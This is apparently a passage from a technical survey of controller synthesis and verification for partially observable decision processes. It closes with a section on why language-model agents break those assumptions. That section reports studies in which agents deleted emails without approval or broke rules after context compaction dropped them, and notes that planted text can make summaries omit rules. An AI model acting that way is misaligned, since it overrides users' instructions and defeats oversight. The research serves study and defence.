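Instead of a continuous range, an engineer can list a few complete models and assume that one of them is correct and stays correct. If the agent sees the state but doesn't know which model applies, the problem is a multi-environment Markov decision process. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) compares judging a controller by its result in the worst model with judging it by its average result across the models, weighted by each model's prior probability.

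In their example, a deck has two cards of one type and one of another. A player can draw as many times as they like before guessing which type is in the majority. This is the patch test with an error rate of one third, so a counter guesses wrong with probability 1/(1 + 2ᵏ). This probability is about 0.1% for k = 10 and stays above zero for every k.

Judging a controller by its average failure probability over the models gives the same almost-sure and limit-sure answers as judging it on each model separately, as long as every model has a positive prior probability. If the smallest of these prior probabilities is d, a controller whose average failure probability is at most d·ε fails with probability at most ε in every model.

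Both questions are PSPACE-complete for parity conditions, but solvable in polynomial time if the number of models is fixed. By contrast, the limit-sure question is undecidable for POMDPs in general. The difference arises because the correct model never changes, so an observation can't, on average, leave the agent more uncertain about which model is correct. In the backup task, the agent can become more uncertain simply by waiting.

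Bordais and Raskin also show how to approximate the best probability of success. Their algorithm drops a model from the list once the agent's belief in it is close to zero. Dropping a model with probability η changes the best average probability of success by at most η, and the problem is easier to solve with fewer models. To find the best worst-case probability, one looks for the prior under which the best average is lowest.

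The patch test with an unknown error rate fits this format, since neither the patch nor the error rate changes. Candidate rates of 10%, 20% and 30% give three models for a good patch and three for a faulty one. The limit-sure guarantee still holds, because good patches pass most of their tests in every model and faulty ones fail most of theirs. It fails if 90% is added as a candidate rate, because a good patch with a 90% error rate produces the same distribution of test results as a faulty one with a 10% error rate. No controller can then guarantee a correct decision with probability above 50%.

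If the state is hidden too, researchers call the list of models a hidden-model POMDP. Hudák and colleagues extract controllers for such problems from neural networks. A list with one entry is an ordinary POMDP, so all the undecidability results still apply. Checking a given controller is still straightforward, because a program can test it in each model separately and report the lowest probability.

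Suppose the fixed-wait backup agent has to survive 1,000 rotations with probability 99%. If each waiting step finishes the backup with probability 0.5, the agent needs k = 17 waiting steps. If that probability could be either 0.5 or 0.4, the agent needs k = 23.

The true model may not be on the list, and even a list that includes both ends of a range can miss the worst case. In the packet example, the routes match with probability 52% at either end of the range but only 50% in the middle. For the backup agent, the engineer only has to check the lowest plausible completion rate, because a slower backup always makes a premature rotation more likely.

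## Computing controllers in practice

The exact algorithm for finite-memory controllers accepts every parity condition, but it can take exponential time, and the largest model in its 2014 tests had about 4,000 states. Newer programs handle models with hundreds of thousands of states, but most accept only narrower requirements, such as reaching a target, and all of the newer programs may fail to find a controller even if one exists.

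Reachability covers more than it seems to. A program that minimises the probability of reaching a bad state can handle safety, and the product with an automaton turns any requirement on finite runs into reachability. Requirements such as "rotate again and again" are different. Baier and colleagues reduce Büchi conditions to reachability by ending the run with probability ½ after each visit to a target state, but this works only for the almost-sure question. Take the backup agent that waits ten steps before each rotation, and let x be its chance of reaching the added final state. Each rotation is good with probability 1023/1024. The run then ends half the time and otherwise continues as before, so

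x = (1023/1024) · (½ + ½x),

which gives x = 99.8%. The agent's true probability of long-run success is 0. A program that maximised x could therefore return a controller that is certain to fail.

### Searching through small controllers

The program PAYNT searches through controllers of a fixed size. It takes a POMDP, a target or a reward, and a number of memory states. It returns a deterministic controller and its value, which is the probability of reaching the target or the expected total reward. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) introduced this approach, which starts with little memory and adds more step by step.

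PAYNT rules out many controllers at once. It fixes some of a controller's choices and lets an imaginary agent that sees the hidden state make the rest. Seeing the state can only help, so if the imaginary agent misses the required value, every real controller with the same fixed choices misses it too. In the patch test, suppose the fixed choices are to test once and deploy if the patch passes. A faulty patch passes with probability 0.1, so even the imaginary agent succeeds with probability at most 1 − ½ · 0.1 = 95%. If the requirement is 99%, this one calculation rules out every controller that starts this way. If the imaginary agent meets the requirement, PAYNT fixes another choice and tries again.

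*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with about 20 billion candidate controllers. PAYNT found the best controller with three memory states after 105 checks, then needed another 440 to prove that no controller of that size is better.

SMPMC, the program in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, uses a solver for logical formulas to pick choices. When a partial controller can't succeed, SMPMC drops the choices that had no influence on the failure, and the solver never tries the remaining combination again. On 106 benchmarks with a 30-minute limit each, SMPMC solved 88 and PAYNT solved 86, where solving means either finding a solution or proving that none exists. Each solved some that the other did not. Some models had more than a million states, so the number of open choices seems to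 matter more than the number of states.

### Exploring beliefs

Storm can also build controllers by exploring beliefs. It starts from the initial belief and computes the beliefs that each action and observation can lead to, up to some limit. At that limit, it assumes that the agent switches to a simple fixed controller. The result is a finite, fully observable decision process, which Storm can solve with standard methods. An agent could carry out the resulting plan, so the plan's value is a lower bound on the best possible value.

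In the patch test, the belief depends only on passes minus fails. If Storm stops exploring at +3 and −3 and has the agent deploy or discard the patch there, the solution is the counter with k = 3, which is right 99.86% of the time. Exploring further gives a better controller, but one that needs more memory.

When there are too many beliefs to explore, the result depends heavily on the boundary controller. Any finite-memory controller can play this part. If V(s, m) is its value from hidden state s and memory state m, then its value from belief b is

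max over m of Σₛ b(s) · V(s, m).

Storm has to calculate V only once, and each boundary belief then needs only a few weighted sums.

SAYNT, which Andriushchenko, Bork and their co-authors built, runs both methods in turn. Storm uses PAYNT's controllers as boundary controllers, and PAYNT uses Storm's controllers to choose which actions to try first and how much memory to allow. In the example with 20 billion candidates, Storm has to explore only nine beliefs. Its controller takes three different actions after the same observation, so PAYNT needs at least three memory states. With this information, PAYNT finds the best controller after 23 checks instead of 105.

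PAYNT can also help Storm. In another small example, the best plan is to repeat one action, which reaches the target in 4 steps on average. PAYNT finds this plan in under a second. Storm explores 1,000 beliefs and gets an average of about 4.1 steps, because its boundary controller picks actions at random.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also built a larger model that combines both difficulties, with a 15-minute limit and the aim of reaching the target in as few steps as possible:

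| Method | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| Storm alone | 18,870 |
| PAYNT alone | 8,223 |
| Storm with PAYNT's controller at the boundary | 6,471 |
| SAYNT | 4,805 (the optimum) |

SAYNT accepts reachability and expected total reward, but not general parity conditions.

### Training a network and extracting a controller

Large models have too many possible controllers and beliefs to search. Lexpop, by Hudák and colleagues, instead finds good behaviour by trial and error. It takes a POMDP with a target or a reward and produces a finite-memory controller with a verified value.

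**Training.** Lexpop trains a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of numbers that it updates after each observation. Training runs 256 simulated copies of the POMDP at once and uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the probability of actions that led to higher reward. The 4,000 rounds of training take about 23 minutes.

The training reward differs from the real requirement. In reachability tasks the network gets 40 points for reaching the target, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.995. Reaching the target after 600 steps is therefore worth only about 5% as much as reaching it at once. This discount keeps the training stable, but the network may learn to prefer a fast route to a more reliable one. Storm evaluates the final controller against the original requirement, so the discount doesn't distort the verified value.

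**Extraction.** Lexpop then records about a million steps of the network's behaviour and uses one of two methods to build a small controller that imitates it.

- *Alergia* arranges the recorded histories in a tree. It merges two points in the tree if statistical tests find no difference in how the network behaves afterwards. The merged points become the memory states, so their number depends on the data.
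- *SIG* trains a second network to imitate the first. Between steps, the second network may remember only which of N memory states it is in. A hard choice among N states would prevent gradient-based training, so SIG uses a blurred one, softmax((p + g)/τ), where p holds a score for each memory state, g is random noise and τ controls the blur. As τ shrinks during training, the result approaches a choice of a single state. Lexpop then feeds every pair of memory state and observation into the trained network and writes the answers into a table, which is the controller.

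**Verification.** Storm builds the Markov chain of the POMDP and the extracted controller and calculates its value.

Extraction takes two to eight minutes, so the whole process takes about 30 minutes, the same time Hudák and colleagues gave SAYNT. Higher is better in all the results below. The last three rows show probabilities of reaching a target, and the others show rewards or negative costs. Each Lexpop figure is the average of the middle half of ten runs.

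| Model | States | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Alergia (memory states) | SIG (3 memory states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
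| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

On evade-n17, controllers with three or four memory states reach the target about 85% of the time, compared with 58% for SAYNT. On the large models, SAYNT mostly fails to improve on its first memoryless controller within the time limit. On the much smaller rocks-16, SAYNT can use its full knowledge of the model and clearly does better. The choice of models probably helps Lexpop somewhat, since its developers enlarged the intercept and evade models for these tests.

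### What the guarantee covers

The verified value applies to the extracted controller. The network's figures come only from simulation, because its memory is too large to verify. The memory layer outputs 32 numbers, and if each takes 32 bits, they have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible combinations. An engineer who deploys the drone network because it scored 0.61 in simulation can't rely on the verified 0.58, which describes a different controller. The network may well be better, but it could also fail in situations the simulations missed.

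Lexpop handles only reachability and rewards. Anyone can run the recurrent-class test on an extracted controller, but controllers from SIG will often fail it because they draw their next memory state from a softmax distribution, which gives every option a positive probability. Suppose SIG imitates the backup agent that waits for a truthful report, with the two memory states "not ready" and "ready". The imitation has a tiny chance of moving to "ready" without a report, so it will eventually lose data with probability 1. An engineer could set the tiny probabilities to zero and check the controller again.

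### Controllers for several possible models

Lexpop also has a version for hidden-model POMDPs, where one controller has to do well in the worst of several models. It trains the network on a few of the models and extracts a controller. PAYNT then finds the model on which this controller does worst, Lexpop adds that model to the training set, and the cycle repeats. Lexpop runs about 60% of the simulators on the newest model, 24% on the one before it, and so on.

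Hudák and colleagues compared this with rfPG, which repeatedly adjusts a small controller's probabilities to improve its worst-case value. They gave each method one hour. The table shows average worst-case values, and higher is again better.

| Model | States | Possible models | rfPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
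| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

rfPG wins on the two smallest models and Lexpop on the larger ones. The gap on drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles is so wide partly because rfPG had to make do with a single memory state there. With more, it couldn't finish even its first adjustment within the hour.

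Extraction loses more value here than with a single model. On avoid-large, the gap between the network and the extracted controller grew as the network improved. When the researchers trained the imitating network without the limit on its memory, it performed as well as the original, so the loss comes from restricting the memory to at most ten states. The choice of training models also matters. When Lexpop picked them at random on drone-2-6-1, training became unstable, and the extracted controllers did far worse than the network.

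### Planning for LTL while the agent runs

Zhou and colleagues' program accepts any LTL formula. It plans as the agent runs, choosing one action at a time, and can later switch to a fixed controller with a certified lower bound on its probability of success.

Before the run starts, the program builds the product of the POMDP and an automaton for the formula, then searches for winning supports. A winning support is a set of product states from which a single controller succeeds with probability 1, whichever state is the true one. There can be exponentially many supports, so the program considers only those containing a state from which a fully informed agent could satisfy the requirement forever without leaving a fixed region.

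During the run, the agent's belief support may contain several winning supports. The certified bound is the largest probability that the belief assigns to any one of them. In the patch test, "good" is a winning support because the agent can deploy, and "faulty" is one because it can discard. The support containing both is not winning, since no single action suits both. After two passes the belief in "good" is 98.8%, so the agent can deploy with a certified success probability of 98.8% or keep testing to try to raise that probability.

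At each step, the program chooses between these options by simulating 30,000 possible futures of up to 200 steps each. The search includes every winning support as an extra action that ends the planning and hands over to that support's controller.

In one small example, the agent's final belief assigns probability 0.8 to a winning support, so the plan succeeds at least 80% of the time. An older method that rewards the agent as if it could see the state reports a success probability of 1 for the same problem, but its controller never succeeds.

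The program calculates supports exactly but approximates the belief with random samples. In the example, 79.2% of the samples fell in the winning support. To get a rigorous bound, an engineer should calculate the belief by Bayes' rule before the switch.

With enough planning, the bound can come arbitrarily close to the success probability of any finite-memory controller for the product. When such a controller succeeds, its Markov chain eventually enters a recurrent class that satisfies the requirement. The agent knows its current memory state m, and the hidden states paired with m in such a class together form a winning support. The bound therefore stays below the best achievable probability only when unlimited memory does better than finite memory. For example, the backup task without progress reports has no winning supports, so the bound is 0, although an agent that keeps increasing its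 waits can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### Testing the reduction to a Büchi condition

Zhou and colleagues replace the formula with a Büchi condition in the product. This can lower the best success probability if the agent has to make the automaton's guesses, as in the hidden coin toss. Under their definitions the agent does have to make them, because the automaton's jump is one of the agent's actions, and it moves every pair in the support at once. In the coin example, the certified bound could therefore be 50% instead of 100%.

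The bounds are still valid, but they can be too low. Among the benchmarks, this could affect tasks of the form "reach a place and stay there", but not "visit a goal again and again and avoid traps", which has a deterministic Büchi automaton. A deterministic parity automaton would remove the guessing, but controllers that track only the support would then no longer be enough.

The proof also wrongly concludes that, in the regions the program certifies, a deterministic controller whose actions depend only on the support always succeeds. Suppose a hidden switch is in position 1 or 2. Action a reaches the target with probability ½ in position 1, and action b does the same in position 2. Otherwise nothing changes, and after each visit to the target the switch is set again at random. Until the agent reaches the target, its support contains both positions, so such a controller always plays a or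 always plays b. Eventually the switch lands in the position where that action has no effect, and the agent gets stuck. An agent that tosses a coin at each step to choose between a and b visits the target infinitely often with probability 1. The certified bound is therefore correct only if the agent may act at random or remember more than the support.

### How the LTL planner scales

The time in this table is the sum of the preparation and the planning, on a single processor thread.

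| Model | Requirement | Product states | Success probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 60 states | Reach C and stay there | 180 | 0.707 | 53 s |
| Rock sample, 7 × 7 | Reach a good rock and stay there | 2,352 | 0.003 | 161 s |
| Grid, 10 × 10 | Visit goal 1 again and again, avoid traps | 200 | 0.726 | 24 s |
| Grid, 50 × 50 | The same | 5,000 | 0.530 | 70 s |
| Grid, 100 × 100 | The same | 20,000 | 0.308 | 138 s |
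| Grid, 120 × 120 | The same | 28,800 | 0.058 | 250 s |
| Grid, 120 × 120 | Visit goal 1 once, avoid traps | 43,200 | 0.000 | 374 s |
| Grid, 120 × 120 | Follow every visit to goal 2 with one to goal 1, avoid traps | 43,200 | 1.000 | 189 s |

The running time grows slowly, but the guarantee gets much weaker on large grids. The last requirement remains easy, possibly because an agent can satisfy it without ever visiting a goal.

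The low values reflect the limits of the search as well as the difficulty of the tasks, so the value of 0.000 doesn't mean that the task is impossible. On the 50 × 50 grid, the program reports 0.334 for visiting goal 1 once and 0.530 for visiting it repeatedly. But every run that visits the goal repeatedly also visits it once, so a single visit must be at least as achievable. The program's automaton for a single visit has three states instead of two, which makes the product larger and the search harder.

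### Learning a controller from a planner's answers

Online planners can be too slow for agents that must react quickly, and most come with no guarantee. CPLUS, a system by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses a planner only before deployment. It takes a POMDP, a set of bad observations and a threshold, and returns a deterministic finite-memory controller that stays safe with probability above the threshold. It also handles reaching a target within a fixed number of steps and reaching a target while avoiding bad states, but not general parity conditions.

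CPLUS queries the planner for its actions after various short histories and records them in a table. It merges histories into one memory state if the table shows no difference in how the planner behaves after them. Storm then checks the resulting controller. If the controller fails, Storm returns a list of unsafe runs, and CPLUS searches them for a point where the planner would have acted differently from the controller. If it finds one, it adds that case to the table and builds a new controller. Otherwise, it stops without a verified controller.

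On the grid four cells wide, CPLUS first builds a controller that always moves the robot right. The planner would have moved it up or down after three moves, and adding this case produces a controller that passes the check.

CPLUS never returns an unsafe controller, even with a bad planner, though a bad planner can make it fail to find one. If the planner follows a finite-memory rule whose probability of staying safe exceeds the threshold by a small margin, CPLUS always finds a controller. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any controller stays safe with a probability above the threshold, some finite-memory controller does too, so it is enough to search for finite-memory controllers. This holds because, with probability 1, a run that stays safe forever reaches a belief from which the agent can guarantee safety. A finite-memory controller can copy the original for long enough to reach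 such a belief in almost all of these runs, then keep the agent safe by tracking the belief's support.

The tests had a 600-second limit. CPLUS does well when the controller needs a lot of memory but the model has few observations. In one hallway with 154 states, the agent has to move right 50 times and then down. CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, or 23 seconds with Storm as the planner. PAYNT found no controller. Storm alone needed a second, but its controller acts at random. In a card-guessing game with 197 states, CPLUS needed 225 seconds and 356 memory states. It failed on the next larger game, which has 356 states.

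PAYNT is much better when little memory is enough. On four of five random 20 × 20 grids with holes, it found a memoryless controller with more than a 50% chance of staying safe, taking about 0.01 seconds each. CPLUS found no controller above 50% on any of the five, although it solved them all with a threshold of 20%, in 7 seconds on average. Storm's belief exploration certified a safety probability of 0 on every grid, even after exploring millions of beliefs, because it had no safe controller for the beliefs at the boundary of its exploration.

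### Memory that holds real numbers

All these programs need a finite list of states and actions. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) presents Verena, a program that handles positions, speeds and steering commands that can be any real number. Verena accepts only safety requirements and gives sure guarantees. It treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any outcome the model allows, so the engineer must supply bounds on sensor errors but no probabilities.

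In their example, a robot moves one unit to the right per step towards a wall at position 7. The wall has two doors, at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. The robot can change its height by up to 1 per step, but it gets only one reading of its height, at position 1, from a beacon. The reading is always exactly 1 too high or 1 too low, and the robot never finds out which.

The agent can still pass safely by remembering one number, w. It sets w to the beacon's reading and adds each later change in height. Its true height is then always w − 1 or w + 1. If it steers w to 1.5, its height is 0.5 or 2.5, and both are inside a door.

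Verena finds such a memory automatically. It explores a few steps of play and writes a formula for the hidden states that are possible after each history. It merges formulas that differ only in their constants, such as "height 0.5 or 2.5" and "height 1.5 or 3.5", into a single formula with a memory variable in place of the constants. Verena then solves the game in which the agent sees its own memory, using logical formulas to avoid listing the values.

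Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 problems from drone control, robot navigation, spacecraft landing and network congestion control. It solved 29 of them within 300 seconds each, either by building a controller or by proving that none exists. The median time was 15.6 seconds and the longest was 218 seconds. The controllers were small, with a median of two memory variables.

Choosing the right thing to remember made a large difference. On these problems and 15 others with finitely many actions, Verena solved 44 of 45, but only 27 when it had to remember the last two or three observations instead. The congestion problems show why a fixed window may not be enough. A sender that learns about lost data one round late has to remember the rate it is trying and the limits it has already established.

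Verena may run forever on some problems. This is unavoidable, because safety games with infinitely many states are undecidable even when the agent sees everything.

### The methods side by side

The first row refers to the 2014 program by Chatterjee and colleagues. Sizes and times come from the published tests, which used different computers and tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

| Method | Requirements | Largest model | Time | Guarantee |
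|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | Every parity condition | 3,921 states | 15 s | Almost-sure, or proof that no finite-memory controller exists |
| PAYNT and SMPMC | Reachability, total reward | Over 1 million states | 30-minute limit | Value of the controller, or proof that none of that size is good enough |
| SAYNT | Reachability, total reward | 520,000 states | 30-minute limit | Value of the controller |
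| Lexpop, one model | Reachability, total reward | 520,000 states | 25–31 minutes | Value of the extracted controller, not of the network |
| Lexpop, several models | Reachability, total reward | 262,000 states, 400 models | 1-hour limit | Worst value of the extracted controller over all the models |
| Zhou and colleagues | All of LTL | 43,200 product states | 189–374 s | Lower bound on success, which was 0 for one task of this size |
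| CPLUS | Safety, bounded reachability, reaching a target while avoiding bad states | Grid with 400 cells | 7 s | Probability above the threshold |
| Verena | Safety | Infinitely many states and actions | Median 15.6 s | Sure, or proof that no controller exists |

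## How language-model agents break the assumptions

The methods described so far need a model of the environment and a controller small enough to analyse. An agent built on a language model usually has neither. In such an agent, an ordinary program sends the language model a text and reads the reply as an action, such as searching the web or deleting a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and repeats the cycle.

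*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language-model agent as a language model with a memory store, a function that retrieves entries from it and a function that writes to it. This fits the definition of a controller well. The memory state is the current text and the contents of the store. The action rule is the language model plus the program that interprets its replies. The update rule adds new text, writes to the store and sometimes shortens the text. The results in the earlier sections apply if this memory is finite, both rules stay the same, and someone can write down the environment's states and probabilities.

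### The context as memory

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can take in only a limited number at once, called its context window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with on the order of T^K states. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of 200,000, that is

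(10⁵)^200,000 = 10^1,000,000.

Storing one of these contexts takes 200,000 · log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3.3 million bits, or about 415 kilobytes. The memory is therefore finite, and by the general memory bound it has enough bits for a two-priority problem with about 550,000 hidden states. The hard part is the check, which has to follow every reachable pair of environment state and memory state.

Most of these contexts are gibberish that no agent would produce. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones as T · b^(K−1), where b is the number of plausible next tokens. But even with b = 2, about 10^60,211 contexts remain.

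Files and databases give an agent more memory. *Are Agents Just Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by their memory and treats those that can read and write external storage as equivalent to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited storage. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it ever takes a given action, so for agents with unlimited storage even checking a single controller is undecidable. Real disks are finite, so an agent with one terabyte of storage is still a finite-memory controller, although the disk multiplies its possible memory states by up to 2^(8 × 10¹²). *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also notes that weights, tokens, memory and code all have finite encodings, but that this alone doesn't make the computation polynomial.

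### Instructions that a summary leaves out

Long tasks produce more text than the context window can hold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, compaction. When the window is nearly full, typically at 90–95%, the program asks a language model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary.

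Compaction and the merging construction for finite-memory controllers both map many memory states to one. The merging construction preserves the controller's success because it merges two memory states only if their records agree. Compaction by summary has no such condition. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), what a summary keeps depends on what the summarising model treats as important at that moment.

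Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The compaction summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). Even when the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions, so keeping a rule in context doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it.

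Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern with seven models and nine tasks. In each task, a request conflicts with an earlier rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% on average and 59% for the two worst models. In a subset of the tests, a judging model checked whether the rule had survived compaction. The agents violated none of the rules that had survived and 38% of those that had not.

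The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries, but in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. Chen asked for very short summaries, which made the problem worse. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived in the summaries rose from 23% to 88%.

Salle and colleagues used longer and more realistic tasks. In one benchmark, the agent must rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. The first summary of the agent's context left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Both are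 older models, and newer ones may write better summaries. The agents that cheated in these runs started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries produced by compaction dropped 19% of the users' constraints. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build (goals, in this report's terms) but 37% of those about what not to do or touch (safety rules). An agent can often work out its goal from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the deleted text.

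The share of constraints lost in summaries varies widely between studies. Wang and colleagues found an average loss of 83%. They usually inserted each constraint once into about 100,000 tokens of unrelated text, and most of their summarisers were small models.

If nothing restores a lost rule, "rule lost" behaves much like "data lost" in the backup example. If each summary keeps the rule with probability r, the rule survives n summaries with probability rⁿ, which is 37% for r = 0.99 and n = 100 and approaches zero as n grows. The measured losses don't follow this formula exactly. At the loss rate measured after the first summary, an average of fewer than 0.1 of the three rules would have survived ten summaries, but about one did. One likely reason is that the models differ so much.

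A program can avoid the problem by handling rules separately from the summarisation. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract the constraints and append them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen reinserted the rule after every compaction, which used about 47 tokens and brought violations in the main tests back to zero. Violations also did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the program never summarised.

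Long-term memory stores can lose restrictions too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, rewriting the stored memories kept a claim but dropped the limits on how the agent could use it. Storing a label of each memory's authority alongside it stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

### A controller that doesn't stay the same

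Language models usually choose each token at random, according to probabilities they compute from the context. This fits the definition of a controller, which allows random actions. But softmax, the standard formula for these probabilities, makes every one of them positive, so an agent that samples from the full distribution can produce any action in any context, including a forbidden one.

Because there are finitely many contexts, the chance of the forbidden action never falls below some positive value. Like the fixed-wait backup agent, an agent that runs forever will therefore break the rule with probability 1 if the action stays available. This matters little for short tasks if the chance is always tiny. At one in a billion per decision, the risk over a thousand decisions is about one in a million. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens or set the "temperature" to 0, which means always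 taking the most likely token.

Even at temperature 0, the same request can get different replies. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) notes that cloud services don't guarantee identical results. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the computer rounds its sums. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen.

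If this variation follows fixed probabilities, it is part of the action rule. But it may instead depend on how busy the server is, which neither the controller nor the environment model includes. An engineer could allow for this by giving each action a range of probabilities and calculating the worst case, as for a robust Markov chain.

Providers may also replace the model behind a service. A verdict on a finite-memory controller applies only to that controller's fixed rules, so the old verdict doesn't cover the new model. Keeping the same weights avoids this problem, but the weights are only part of the controller, and Chen's test with GLM-5.1 shows how much the summariser alone can matter. A verdict therefore has to specify the summariser and the surrounding program as well as the model.

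### An environment that nobody can write down

A POMDP needs a list of states and the probability of every transition and observation. No such list exists for the web, and nobody knows the probability that a user will change a request halfway through a task or that a search tool will return an outdated page. Logs can provide estimates for events that have happened before, but an event's absence from the logs doesn't show that its probability is zero.

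Language models are not a reliable source for the missing information either. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked three models questions with known answers about seven small environments, and the best model was right 85% of the time.

An attacker can plant text in a web page or a tool's output to make the agent fail, and can keep changing the text until it works. Such inputs have no fixed probabilities, so the right model is a game against an opponent whose possible moves include every text that fits into the page. Chen showed that planted text can make a summary leave out a rule, and that text tuned to do this worked against every model tested. An attacker can therefore influence the agent's memory update as well as its next action.

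| Assumption | Problem | Does it fail in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| The memory is finite | The context alone has about 10^1,000,000 possible contents | No, but the check is too large |
| The memory follows a fixed update rule | A language model writes the summaries | No, if the summariser never changes; the check is too large |
| The action rule is fixed | Replies vary with server load, and providers replace models | Yes, unless someone freezes the whole system |
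| The states and probabilities are known | Nobody can list them for web pages, users or tools | Yes |
| The environment's probabilities are fixed | Attackers choose some of the inputs | Yes; a game model is necessary |

Faster computers could help only with the first two. For the others, an engineer must either restrict the agent or its environment until the assumption holds, or accept a weaker guarantee.

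### Querying a model in every reachable state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, restrict both. The environment is a small decision process with known probabilities, and the prompt describes its current state. In each state s, the agent takes the action

π(s) = O(f(I(s))),

where I turns the state into a prompt, f is the language model and O turns the reply into an action. Their program starts in the initial state and asks the model for an action. It looks up which states can follow, asks again in each of those, and continues until it finds no new states. The result is a finite Markov chain, which Storm checks.

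Five small models were tested on three tasks: driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing a frozen lake without falling into the water, and trading without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with the total time for building and checking the chain in brackets.

| Controller | Taxi | Frozen lake | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (34 s) | 0.98 (15,276 s) | No result after 5 hours |
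| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (13 s) | 0.97 (13 s) | 0.15 (678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (7 s) | 0.96 (3 s) | 0 (10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (21 s) | 0.96 (14 s) | 0 (133 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (5 s) | 0 (0.5 s) | 0 (8 s) |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0 (5 s) | 0.18 (under 1 s) | 0 (under 1 s) |

Mistral's perfect score on the frozen lake is misleading because the agent stays safe without ever reaching the goal. Its chain has only four states, and the goal is six moves from the start. The trained network falls in with probability 0.18, which is consistent with the best possible probability of reaching the goal, 0.822. These models are small enough to run on one ordinary computer, so their scores are weak evidence of how leading models would perform.

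The method gives exact results, but it requires an agent that observes the full state and has no memory. It also needs a fixed random seed, so that each prompt gets the same reply every time. Waiting for these replies takes up almost all of the running time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took more than four hours for a lake environment with 17 states.

Adding memory would multiply the number of prompts. Each move on the lake has up to three possible outcomes, so if the prompt contained the whole history, there could be up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different prompts after twenty moves. Llama takes about 0.8 seconds per state, so asking it for an action for every prompt would take roughly 85 years.

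### Letting a language model write the controller

Another option is to use the language model only before deployment. Gross had two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write every weight of a small neural network that acts as the controller. Storm checks the network, and if the network fails, the language model gets the result and edits the weights. The final network never changes, so server load and model updates no longer affect the controller.

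A language model can write such weights because simple networks can express exact rules. With relu(z) = max(0, z), the expression

relu(x − c + 1) − relu(x − c)

equals 1 if the whole number x is at least c, and 0 otherwise. Two artificial neurons can therefore test whether the fuel level is at least 4, and another can combine several such tests.

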